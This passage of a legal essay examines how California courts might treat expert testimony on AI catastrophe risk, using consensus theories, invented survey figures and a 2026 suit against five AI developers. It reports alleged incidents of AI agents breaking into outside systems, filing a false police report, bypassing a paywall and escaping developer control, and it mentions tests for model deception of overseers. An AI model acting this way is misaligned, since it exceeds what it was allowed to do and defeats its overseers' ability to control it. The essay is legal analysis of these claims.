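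Cheng's consensus requires more than a majority but not unanimity, and it has no numerical cutoff, partly because the parties would manipulate one. A position qualifies if reasonable experts, including those who disagree with it, would agree that it is their community's position. Cheng's rule differs from the Kelly rule in two ways that would help someone offering an AI catastrophe claim. It concerns whether the community believes a fact, while the Kelly rule usually concerns whether the community trusts a method. And if the community is divided, the jury still hears the evidence and decides for itself.

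Robert Evans, one of the two sociologists who distinguished contributory from interactional expertise, raised an objection that applies directly to AI. In a reply also called *The Consensus Rule* (Evans 2022), he argues that whether a field agrees on a claim depends on how the claim is phrased. Scientists may agree that two things are correlated but disagree about whether one causes the other. Practical problems also cross disciplines, so two communities may each hold a firm consensus that contradicts the other's. The experts would then argue about whose consensus counts instead of about the science.

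Cheng answers that jurors can handle that argument, because choosing between two reports of what a group believes takes no scientific training. This seems too optimistic, since outsiders rarely know who speaks for a discipline or which of its factions is marginal. Evans would keep the deference to experts but have a judge work out the consensus at a pretrial hearing. The judge could then tell the jury that there is a partial consensus and where it stops. Several of Cheng's critics state the same preference in the title of a later article, *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus* (Caudill 2024). A finding of partial consensus would suit AI catastrophe claims well, but the Kelly rule requires the judge to answer yes or no.

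Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that we can treat a claim as permanently established if at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists would state it as a fact without hedging, and if their community is large, international and diverse. This standard is much stricter than general acceptance because Vickers is looking for claims that will never be overturned. A claim that meets it should satisfy any court, but one that misses it may still be generally accepted. A lawyer could object that requiring 95 percent in court would be arbitrary and would exclude much of the science that courts rely on every day. The diversity requirement is useful at any threshold, because it would stop polygraph examiners from establishing that polygraphs work by agreeing among themselves.

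### Ten invented experts

Suppose ten experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 79 percent. These answers are invented, but their median of 5 percent and mean of 16.2 percent match those for the simplest extinction question in the 2023 survey of conference authors.

| Claim about the chance of extinction | Experts whose answers fit it |
|---|---|
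| At least 1% | 8 of 10 |
| At least 5% | 6 of 10 |
| At least 10% | 4 of 10 |
| Exactly 5%, the median | 2 of 10 |
| Between 11% and 19%, the range around the mean | 0 of 10 |

So the ten experts broadly accept a weak claim but no precise number. A witness who testified that "experts put the chance at 16 percent" would be reporting a figure that wasn't close to any of their answers. The median is better, but eight of the ten would still say it was wrong.

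Anyone who accepts "at least 10 percent" must also accept "at least 1 percent", so lowering the threshold never reduces agreement. A lawyer who has seen the answers can therefore keep lowering it until enough experts agree. All ten would accept "at least 0 percent", but the jury would learn nothing from that. The lawyer should set the threshold before anyone sees the survey and base it on the case, for example on the smallest risk that would affect the legal question.

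Most experts can accept each of two claims without most accepting both. Eight of the ten experts accept "at least 1 percent" and seven accept "at most 10 percent", but only five gave an answer between 1 and 10 percent. A witness who combined the two claims to say that the field puts the risk in that range would overstate the agreement.

The example also illustrates Cheng's complaint that each side in a trial picks its experts from the extremes. The plaintiff would call the expert who said 79 percent, and the defendant would call one of the two who said zero. Jurors would probably conclude that the field was split between people who are sure of disaster and people who are sure of safety, when half the experts gave answers from 1 to 10 percent. Cheng compares asking about the whole community to estimating the mean or the mode (the most common answer) instead of sampling the extremes. That works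 when the answers cluster, but here the mean is 16.2 percent, and 0 and 5 percent tie as the most common answers. Under Cheng's rule, this field would probably have no consensus on the number, and that seems right.

Even the agreement on "at least 1 percent" is fragile. If experts were roughly as sensitive to the "1 in X" format as the people in the 2023 experiment, some who answered 1, 2 or 5 percent might give an answer below 1 percent if asked that way.

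### The same claim in different fields

Now suppose a survey asks 1,300 machine learning researchers and 200 alignment researchers whether they accept the control claim, that nobody has a reliable method for controlling much more capable systems. Forty percent of the machine learning researchers accept it, and 80 percent of the alignment researchers do. For simplicity, nobody belongs to both groups. These figures are invented too.

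| Who counts as the field | Calculation | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers only | 520 of 1,300 | 40% |
| Everyone, with one vote each | 680 of 1,500 | 45% |
| Both groups, with equal weight for each group | Average of 40% and 80% | 60% |
| Alignment researchers only | 160 of 200 | 80% |

The opinions are the same in every row, but the claim goes from a minority view to one that most courts would probably call generally accepted. There is a reasonable argument for each row. Giving each person one vote is simple, and it stops a small specialty from speaking for everyone. But it also makes the result depend on the size of each group, and machine learning may be the larger group because it offers more jobs, which has nothing to do with who understands control.

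Giving the groups equal weight means treating them as two disciplines that each know something the other doesn't. One alignment researcher then counts as much as six and a half machine learning researchers, and a judge would have to explain why. Alignment researchers are the specialists on this claim, which is a good reason to count them alone, but the selection problem is also worst among them. Under the approach in *Nieves*, the claim would fail because one of the two fields doesn't accept it.

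The field that best fits the control claim is alignment researchers together with machine learning researchers who have studied alignment work closely, and none of these rows quite matches it. Suppose that 300 of the 1,300 have done so, and that half of them accept the claim. Adding those 150 to the 160 alignment researchers who accept it gives 310 of 500, or 62 percent. This figure is as hypothetical as the others, but *Leahy* supports the method, because the court wanted a cross-section of people qualified to have an opinion. The judge would have to decide whether 62 percent is a clear majority.

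The 40 percent figure also doesn't show what the other 60 percent think. People who have read the research and think a reliable method exists are the kind of opposition that mattered in *Shirley*, but people who have never considered the question are not. A survey that offers only "agree" and "disagree" can't separate the two groups.

### Uncertain experts and divided experts

Dispersion, the spread between different experts' answers, is easy to confuse with an individual expert's uncertainty. If ten experts all say 50 percent, they agree completely, though each is as unsure as possible about what will happen. If five say zero and five say 100, the average is still 50 percent, but each expert is certain and the field is split in half.

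A court should treat these two fields differently. In the field where everyone says 50 percent, a witness can truthfully report the shared view, and under *Sargon* an opinion is not speculative just because the expert is uncertain. In the split field, any witness who gives a number is giving a view held by at most half the experts.

Published medians often don't show whether a field is undecided or divided. Grace and colleagues gave respondents an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. They asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, and the median answer was "even chance". Almost everyone may have been undecided, or there may have been large groups of believers and skeptics and only a few undecided people. A lawyer should get the full distribution before telling a judge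 what the field thinks of the argument.

Grace and colleagues collected enough detail about when respondents expected human-level AI to separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, which show how unsure that person was. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves to get their 2047 forecast. The averaged curve is wide partly because individuals were unsure and partly because they disagreed, so the researchers plotted a random sample of individual curves beside it.

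They also warned about the band around the average, which was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger. Their caption says that respondents' predictions were not converging. If a thousand people answered in the same proportions as the ten invented experts, a statistician could report a mean of 16.2 percent with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. But 200 of them would still have said zero and 100 would have said 79 percent, so the small margin would not mean that they nearly agreed. It describes how well the survey measured the average, which may not match anyone's answer.

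Survey questions about extinction usually collect only one number from each person, so they can't show how firmly anyone holds it. An expert who says 5 percent might think a colleague's 20 percent is reasonable or absurd. A survey for use in court could ask each respondent for the lowest and highest estimates that a competent colleague could give. If most of the ranges overlapped, the spread would look like ordinary uncertainty within one field. The skeptics and worried participants who argued for eight weeks in 2023 ended with estimates more than a hundredfold apart, so their ranges might not have overlapped.

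### What a wide spread defeats

Lawyers could draw at least three conclusions from a wide spread of answers, and the cases support them to different degrees.

An opponent will say that a wide spread of answers defeats acceptance altogether. The party offering the testimony has to show a consensus, and answers from 0 to 79 percent don't look like one. *Shirley* supports this argument, as does *Leahy*, where the court refused to find acceptance while serious authorities disagreed. The spread is also evidence about the method, because either the experts used the same method and got very different results, or they used different methods and the field has no shared one to accept.

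This argument is convincing for the number and method claims. *Sargon* supports it, since the court there refused to leave a much narrower range of market shares to the jury. But the argument goes too far if it also covers the possibility claim. The critics in *Shirley* and *Reed* said the techniques didn't work. An expert who answers 2 percent and one who answers 40 percent disagree about the size of the risk, but both think AI could cause human extinction. A rule that any wide spread defeats acceptance would exclude a claim both experts accept.

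The party offering the testimony can answer that the spread rules out only precise numbers. DNA evidence is the best precedent. In *People v. Barney* (1992), the California Court of Appeal found that geneticists didn't yet accept the product rule, but confirmed that scientists accepted the laboratory technique for comparing DNA profiles. So a court can accept one part of an expert's work while scientists still disagree about the statistics. Gonzalez Rogers divided Russell's testimony in a similar way, though under federal law, excluding only the opinion that relied on other people's probabilities.

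This argument fits the cases best, but it has two limits. First, what remains without the number must be accepted in its own right. DNA matching had its own laboratory science behind it, whereas the possibility claim still needs an accepted principle. Second, the number may have been what made the evidence useful. Jurors learn little from a DNA match if they can't know whether one person in ten or one in a billion has the same profile, and they learn similarly little from "AI could cause human extinction" without a probability.

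The courts found a way around the second problem for DNA. In *People v. Venegas* (1998), the California Supreme Court accepted figures from a deliberately cautious version of the product rule, which set a minimum frequency for each marker so that errors would tend to favor the defendant. Geneticists could accept the cautious figure while they argued about the exact one. They had population data to show that it was cautious, but nobody has data to show the same for the similar-looking claim that the chance of extinction from AI is "at least 1 percent".

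The third, more ambitious argument is that experts who disagree about the size of the risk still agree that it isn't negligible, and that this agreement is itself a consensus. The 2023 survey supports this, since at least half of those who answered its plainest extinction question gave a chance of 5 percent or more. Under Cheng's rule, if the experts recognized "the risk is not negligible" as their field's position, jurors would have to accept whatever part of it is factual.

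That qualification matters because "negligible" is partly a judgment about values. A 1 percent chance of rain is negligible, but few people would board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that some researchers want to give priority to preventing an existential catastrophe, even if it is unlikely, because it would be irreversible. They add that people disagree about how to balance such risks against others. Cheng says experts deserve no deference on questions of value. The factual part of the claim is that the chance is above some figure, which the witness has to state.

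Agreement that the chance is above 1 percent is also agreement about a conclusion, while the Kelly rule concerns the method. Under *Shirley*, the claim could also fail even if eight experts in ten accept it. The two who said zero may be significant in expertise if they are among the most respected people in the field and have published their reasons. If they are obscure, or rounded down a small number, a judge could reasonably treat the other eight as a clear majority. An anonymous survey can't show which is true.

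Agreement that the risk isn't negligible is more useful when the case doesn't depend on whether the experts are right. If the question is whether a company knew that many specialists were worried, a survey of their worries is direct evidence of what the company could have known. But if the jury has to find that the danger is real, the party offering the testimony would do better to rely on the control claim, or on a possibility claim with a stated mechanism, and ask the field about that claim.

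### A paper that claims "broad consensus"

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal to halt superintelligence research, shows how easy it is to confuse these arguments. It claims "broad consensus" in the field that misaligned AI poses a significant threat, but its introduction says that experts "differ in their assessment of the situation" and that many of them put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent.

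The two passages are consistent, because experts can agree that a threat is significant while disagreeing about how large it is. But the paper's evidence doesn't establish a consensus. The 2023 statement on extinction risk lists who signed but not who declined, and Yoshua Bengio is one person. The three company heads aren't a representative sample, and they have a stake in the question.

In the survey, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The other 62 percent don't refute the consensus, because the paper's claim has no such threshold, and someone who answered 5 percent may well consider that a significant threat. The question also covered extremely bad outcomes of every kind, not only those that misaligned AI might cause.

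Better evidence was available for a modest version of the claim. In Field's small survey, 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is at least a majority for something close to the paper's claim. An honest witness would also have to mention that most of the computational linguists rejected the idea of an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

The paper's argument also needs more than the consensus it claims. Its case for a halt depends on the sentence "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." Experts disagree about whether the chance is 10 percent, and whether 10 percent is unacceptable is a value judgment, although probably an easy one. Many readers would support strong precautions at 1 percent, and a policy paper can reasonably argue that way. But an expert witness who argued the same way would start from a claim that much of the field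 may accept and end with a number that most of the surveyed researchers did not give.

A witness could defend a narrower statement: "In a 2023 survey of AI conference authors, about half of those who answered gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if machines came to outperform people at every task, and 38 percent gave at least 10 percent." The jury would learn what was asked and how the answers were spread, without being told that anybody agreed on a number. The statement would be evidence of what researchers believed in October 2023, and the judge would still have to decide whether the jury may treat those beliefs as evidence of the danger itself.

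## The procedure applied: the 2026 San Francisco suit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco judge to stop five AI developers from building systems more powerful than the ones they already had. The case, *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, is in a state court that still follows a general acceptance rule, so a judge may have to decide which scientific field's acceptance counts for claims about AI catastrophe. Nobody has proved any of the allegations.

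Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX companies. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the filing. They also want an order barring the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into stronger AI.

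Platkin LLP, the law firm that drafted the complaint, writes that the companies' own warnings have the support of "science and independent experts in the field". The lawyers do not specify the field in that passage.

### What the nonprofits would have to prove

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop them. A private plaintiff can sue only after losing money or property. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. They are presumably claiming this as their loss. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. A court can decide this point from budgets and staff records, without hearing from scientists.

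Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the groups object to: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. The groups say these practices create a public nuisance, which roughly means an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

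To grant an injunction, a judge needs evidence that the harm is likely to happen or continue, and the plaintiffs' fear is not enough. The hacking and the escapes have allegedly happened already, so they matter mostly as evidence of what these systems will do next.

Claims under this law go to a judge without a jury. The Kelly rule exists largely to protect jurors, so the companies will find it harder to argue that it is needed here. It probably still applies, since a California appeals court in *In re Amber B.* (1987) applied it to a psychologist's method of detecting sexual abuse, in a child protection case that a judge had decided alone. In practice, though, judges without juries often hear disputed testimony and decide afterwards how much weight to give it.

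### Which court will decide

As of early December 2026, there is no known response in court, removal to federal court or ruling. This is unsurprising because a defendant has 30 days after receiving the complaint to answer it or move the case, and that deadline could not have passed before December 12. Meta declined to comment on the day of the filing, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

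The companies might prefer a federal judge, who would apply Rule 702 instead of the Kelly rule and could follow the exclusion of Russell's opinion in *Musk v. Altman*. But defendants usually can't remove a state-law case to federal court on the ground that the parties are from different states if any defendant is local, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. They would have to show that the suit depends on federal law, which they might be able to do if the nonprofits' argument that the hacking was unlawful rests on the federal computer crime statute.

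Even then, the case might come back. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that a group can't gain the right to sue in federal court just by spending money to oppose something. If a federal judge found that the nonprofits had done no more than that, the judge would normally return the case to San Francisco. The Kelly rule is therefore more likely than not to apply.

A court elsewhere could reach the question first. Claims Journal reported that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models are "aligned with human values". Florida no longer uses the Frye test, so a judge there wouldn't have to identify a relevant scientific community. No ruling from another state would bind a California court, and after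 *Williams* a judge should hesitate to count several rulings that all rely on the same witnesses.

### The Stop AI prosecutions

San Francisco prosecutors have already tried people who said they were acting to prevent extinction. KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) reports that Stop AI, a group that blockaded OpenAI's offices several times, wants a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence. Before an earlier trial date for two members, the group announced that they would use the necessity defense because OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone".

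In June 2026 a jury convicted another member, Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse during a blockade in February 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney said the verdict sent "a resounding message" against endangering public safety as a means to an end (*Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*, 2026). Her sentence was 14 days minus time served, or about a week in jail, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

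None of these cases has a known ruling on expert testimony. The conviction doesn't help much either, because the necessity defense depends on different questions. A defendant must have had no adequate legal alternative and must have reasonably believed that there was an emergency. A jury that considered the defense could have rejected it without forming any view about AI, because Kaufmyn was free to lobby or sue.

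### Sorting the allegations

The complaint mixes all five claims that step one distinguishes, so a lawyer would start by separating them. The last two columns below are analysis, not law.

| What the nonprofits allege | Kind of claim | Likely test in California | Field to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents broke into outside systems and filed a false police report | Behavior | Ordinary evidence, plus *Sargon* for experts who interpret it | Computer security specialists and machine learning researchers |
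| The companies have no reliable way to control their systems | Control | *Sargon* | Alignment researchers and machine learning researchers who know their work |
| Self-improving AI could become impossible for humans to control | Possibility | *Sargon*, unless the witness relies on a new technique | The same group for the technical steps, security scholars and safety engineers for the human response |
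| AI makes a biological attack more likely | Possibility | The Kelly rule, if the witness relies on a new test of what a model can do | Biologists and biosecurity specialists, with machine learning researchers |
| The chance that AI goes "really, really badly" is about 25 percent | Number and method | The Kelly rule for a panel's figure, *Sargon* for a personal one | Researchers who study forecasting and expert judgment |

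Two groups in the last column were not among the four candidates. Computer security specialists investigate break-ins, and most have no stake in whether AI turns out to be dangerous. They can say how an agent got out and what it did, but they have no particular insight into what a stronger system would try to do. Biosecurity specialists are in a similar position. They can judge whether a chatbot's instructions would help someone make a weapon, but not whether the next model will give better instructions.

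### The executives' own words

The nonprofits' best evidence is what the companies' leaders have said, because it doesn't have to pass the Kelly rule, so the judge doesn't need to ask whether any scientists agree. Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true, but California makes an exception for a party's own statements when the other side uses them. A chief executive's statements about the company's products usually qualify, because the chief executive has authority to speak for the company.

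Platkin LLP's long list of quotations includes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Dario Amodei's 25 percent figure, and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also includes a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The mildest quotation is from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who spoke of making sure that superintelligence "serves rather than endangers us".

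Some of these quotations will be harder to use than they look. Each one normally counts only against the speaker's own company, so Amodei's figure is evidence against Anthropic but not against Meta. Some also seem to be too old, because nobody can speak for a company that doesn't exist yet. Altman wrote the blog post that the complaint quotes about the "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, and OpenAI did not exist until that December. The remark about the end of the world also seems to predate the company. Musk's "demon" remark dates from 2014, long before SpaceX had an AI business. The nonprofits could avoid the timing problem by questioning Altman and Musk under oath about what they believe now.

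Musk's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* would already embarrass SpaceX, as would his lawyer's reference to "scientifically accepted" risks, which NTD reported. But the lawyer was representing Musk, not SpaceX, and a party that loses an argument in one case is usually free to argue the opposite in the next.

The quotations also don't support everything the lawyers say about them. The complaint's second paragraph accuses the companies of giving "intolerably high odds" that their creations will cause extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. But none of the executives' statements in the following paragraphs gives a probability of extinction. Amodei did not define "really, really badly", the DeepMind passage describes what could happen without giving odds, and Altman's "probably most likely" is a prediction without a date, followed by a joke about the great companies people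 would build in the meantime.

The most formal document is Anthropic's registration statement for its sale of shares, which the company amended two days before the suit. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Lawyers check every line of such a filing, so the company can't dismiss the warning as an offhand remark. But companies list almost every danger they can think of, since investors may sue over one that was left out. The passage also covers only how large the harm could be, and an insurer would want to know how likely it is too.

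Claims Journal reported a more recent admission by OpenAI. After Florida requested an order, a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. A judge could infer that OpenAI thought its existing safeguards were inadequate. The company would object, because California law generally bars using later precautions to prove earlier fault. The nonprofits could still use the statement to show that the pause they are asking for is possible.

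The executives' statements are strong evidence of what they knew. In a California case about lead paint, an appeals court held manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. If the San Francisco judge follows that model, the nonprofits will have to prove knowledge, and an executive's warning helps prove it whether or not the warning is good science. If the nonprofits offer the same warning to show that AI will cause a catastrophe, its weight depends on the executive's reasons, because running a company doesn't make someone better at estimating the risk of extinction.

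### What the signatures show

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so the nonprofits can offer it as a statement by three of the five developers. Zuckerberg did not sign. The statement shows that many well-known researchers were willing to be publicly associated with the possibility claim, but it gives no probability, date or mechanism.

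The AI company employees' petition from July 2026 comes closer to the control claim, but it would be harder to get into evidence. In federal court, an employee's statement about their own work can be used as evidence against the employer. California courts are stricter and require that the company authorized the person to speak for it, which a petition urging the government to act is unlikely to satisfy. Jakub Pachocki's signature might be usable against OpenAI, since a chief scientist has more authority than most employees, but the company would reply that Pachocki signed as an individual.

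The warnings from individual researchers in autumn 2026 have the same problem. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic and Marcus Williams at OpenAI, but Geoffrey Irving had left both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so his estimate isn't an admission by anyone. Together, the estimates show only that a few people with inside knowledge are very worried.

These documents are more useful for identifying witnesses. The nonprofits could ask the court to make Hubinger testify about what Anthropic's methods of control can and can't do, which Hubinger knows from working on them. The companies would presumably try to keep much of the testimony confidential, but a judge can close part of a hearing.

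### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a statement by the whole field. Yoshua Bengio led the 2026 edition, more than 100 experts contributed to it, and about 30 countries and several international organizations nominated its advisers. The group is broader than any company and includes people who disagree with Bengio about how dangerous AI is.

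Its conclusions help both sides. The companies will quote the finding that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, and the nonprofits will quote the finding that systems are improving at some of the abilities they would need to do so. The contributors wrote that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The first edition, from January 2025, reported that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but so severe that it deserved attention.

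For a judge applying *Leahy*, that passage is close to a finding that there is no consensus on the number. It also suggests that the possibility claim isn't a fringe view, since the experts took the scenario seriously enough to assess it. It doesn't show general acceptance, because nobody polled the field. Governments and the chair chose the contributors, who wrote a chapter together rather than voting on a proposition.

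The two sides would also have to agree on what "loss of control" means. For Bengio's group, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Platkin LLP uses the phrase for incidents in which an AI model acted without human intervention, such as an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Thousands of these incidents could happen without any loss of control in the first sense. A witness who switched from one meaning to the other would make the case sound much stronger than it is.

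Bengio's group also published its conclusion about current systems in February 2026, five months before the escape at OpenAI, so the nonprofits can argue that the conclusion is out of date. The companies can answer that the July escape ended, so humans did regain control.

An expert witness could use this material in California even though it is hearsay. Experts there may tell the court about general knowledge in their field, but they may not pass on facts about the case they only heard from others. A witness could therefore describe what Bengio's group concluded about AI in general, but would need first-hand evidence of what happened inside OpenAI in July.

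### How the claims would probably fare

The predictions in this part are analysis. No judge has ruled on any of these questions, and different testimony could change the answers.

**The incidents.** The nonprofits' best argument is that the incidents are facts the companies' own records can confirm. By their account, OpenAI did not discover the July escape until days later, and companies were soon investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. The companies' best reply is that most of these had ordinary causes, such as a badly configured test environment, and that a newspaper story about a break-in isn't proof of one. A judge would probably admit records and testimony about specific incidents without applying the Kelly rule. The total number of incidents is easier to challenge. If someone used an AI system to search millions of logs for "loss of control" events, the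 count depends on how well that search works, and the companies could ask for proof that scientists accept the method.

**The lack of control.** Testimony that no reliable method of control exists would support what is probably the nonprofits' strongest claim that needs an expert. The witness would be reporting on the state of research, not using a new technique, so *Sargon* should be the only obstacle. The judge would want to know what the witness had read and how they had dealt with contrary work. The companies could argue that "reliable" has no agreed meaning, that their systems follow instructions nearly all the time, and that engineers manage plenty of imperfect technology safely. Those arguments are reasonable, but they concern how much the testimony is worth, and a judge would probably admit it.

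The Kelly rule could cause more trouble for the companies than for the nonprofits. A company that wants to prove its systems are under control may offer results from its own tests, such as one that measures how often a model deceives its overseers or one meant to identify a model's goals from its internal workings. These look like new scientific techniques, so the nonprofits could insist that the company show general acceptance, and object under *Williams* if the only people vouching for a test work for the company that invented it. If outside evaluators have repeated the test and got the same results, the company can rely on *Wakefield*. It could also avoid this dispute by offering no tests and only attacking the nonprofits' evidence, since the nonprofits have to prove their case.

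**The possibility of catastrophe.** Platkin LLP describes a mechanism in which AI starts to improve itself without human intervention and becomes too powerful to control. The nonprofits can argue that this is expert reasoning, and that California's appeals courts have let doctors give novel opinions about what caused an illness without applying the Kelly rule. They can also cite the DeepMind paper. The companies' best argument is that the reasoning has too many untested steps to support an order against anyone, and that the field hasn't accepted the mechanism. In the 2023 survey of conference authors, the median respondent gave even odds that a related argument about runaway progress was broadly correct.

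A judge sitting without a jury would probably let a qualified alignment researcher testify on this but give the testimony limited weight. If the judge did apply the Kelly rule, the claim would probably fail on the existing evidence. Nobody has surveyed the relevant field about this exact mechanism, and the closest survey result, on self-preservation in advanced AI, falls short of a clear majority.

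Testimony on the biological attack claim may or may not depend on a new technique. A biosecurity specialist could explain what a weapon requires without one, but testimony that a particular model makes the job easier would rest on tests of that model. The nonprofits would need to find out who designed the tests, who has repeated them, and whether biologists outside the AI companies think the tests measure anything useful.

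**The probability.** The nonprofits can offer Amodei's 25 percent against Anthropic without showing that he used any method to reach it. They may add that a judge, unlike a jury, won't give a percentage too much weight. The companies can say that Amodei was guessing, that scientists have no accepted way to estimate such a chance, and that after *Shirley* open disagreement among experts is enough to exclude any figure. The companies have the better argument. The judge would probably admit Amodei's figure as a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, but refuse to let an expert present it, or a survey median, as the actual chance of catastrophe.

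The nonprofits may not need a probability. Deciding whether something is a nuisance involves weighing how serious the harm is against how useful the activity is. A probability would make the weighing look more precise, but judges routinely do it without one.

Even if the judge accepts all of this, the nonprofits still have to justify the orders they want. "More capable" needs a measure, because a new model might write better software than the old one but be no better at biology, and machine learning researchers disagree about how to combine such results into one scale. The order against AI directing its own research is easier to define, since a company can say whether a person approved each experiment.

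The companies can also argue that stopping five developers wouldn't stop AI, because others would carry on. Security scholars are the relevant experts on that claim, and respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations survey were almost evenly split on how widely advanced AI will spread. The nonprofits can answer that slowing the leaders would still gain time. On this evidence, the judge is much more likely to order better containment, or human approval of AI-run research, than to freeze development. The narrower orders rest on the incidents and the control claim, which experts can best support.

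Any order may also come too late to do what the nonprofits want. Wilf-Townsend (2026) points out in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI, which began in 2023, had more than 1,300 docket entries by May 2026 and was nowhere near a decision. Judges also become reluctant to rule against an industry once enormous investments depend on it. A hearing on general acceptance would add months, and the field's opinions could change before it ended. The judge could shorten the delay by ruling on the relevant field early, before the parties pay for surveys of the wrong people. But the nonprofits' proposed limit is the companies' best systems as of November 12, 2026. If the case takes as long as the newspaper's, the judge would have to order the companies to go back several generations of models.
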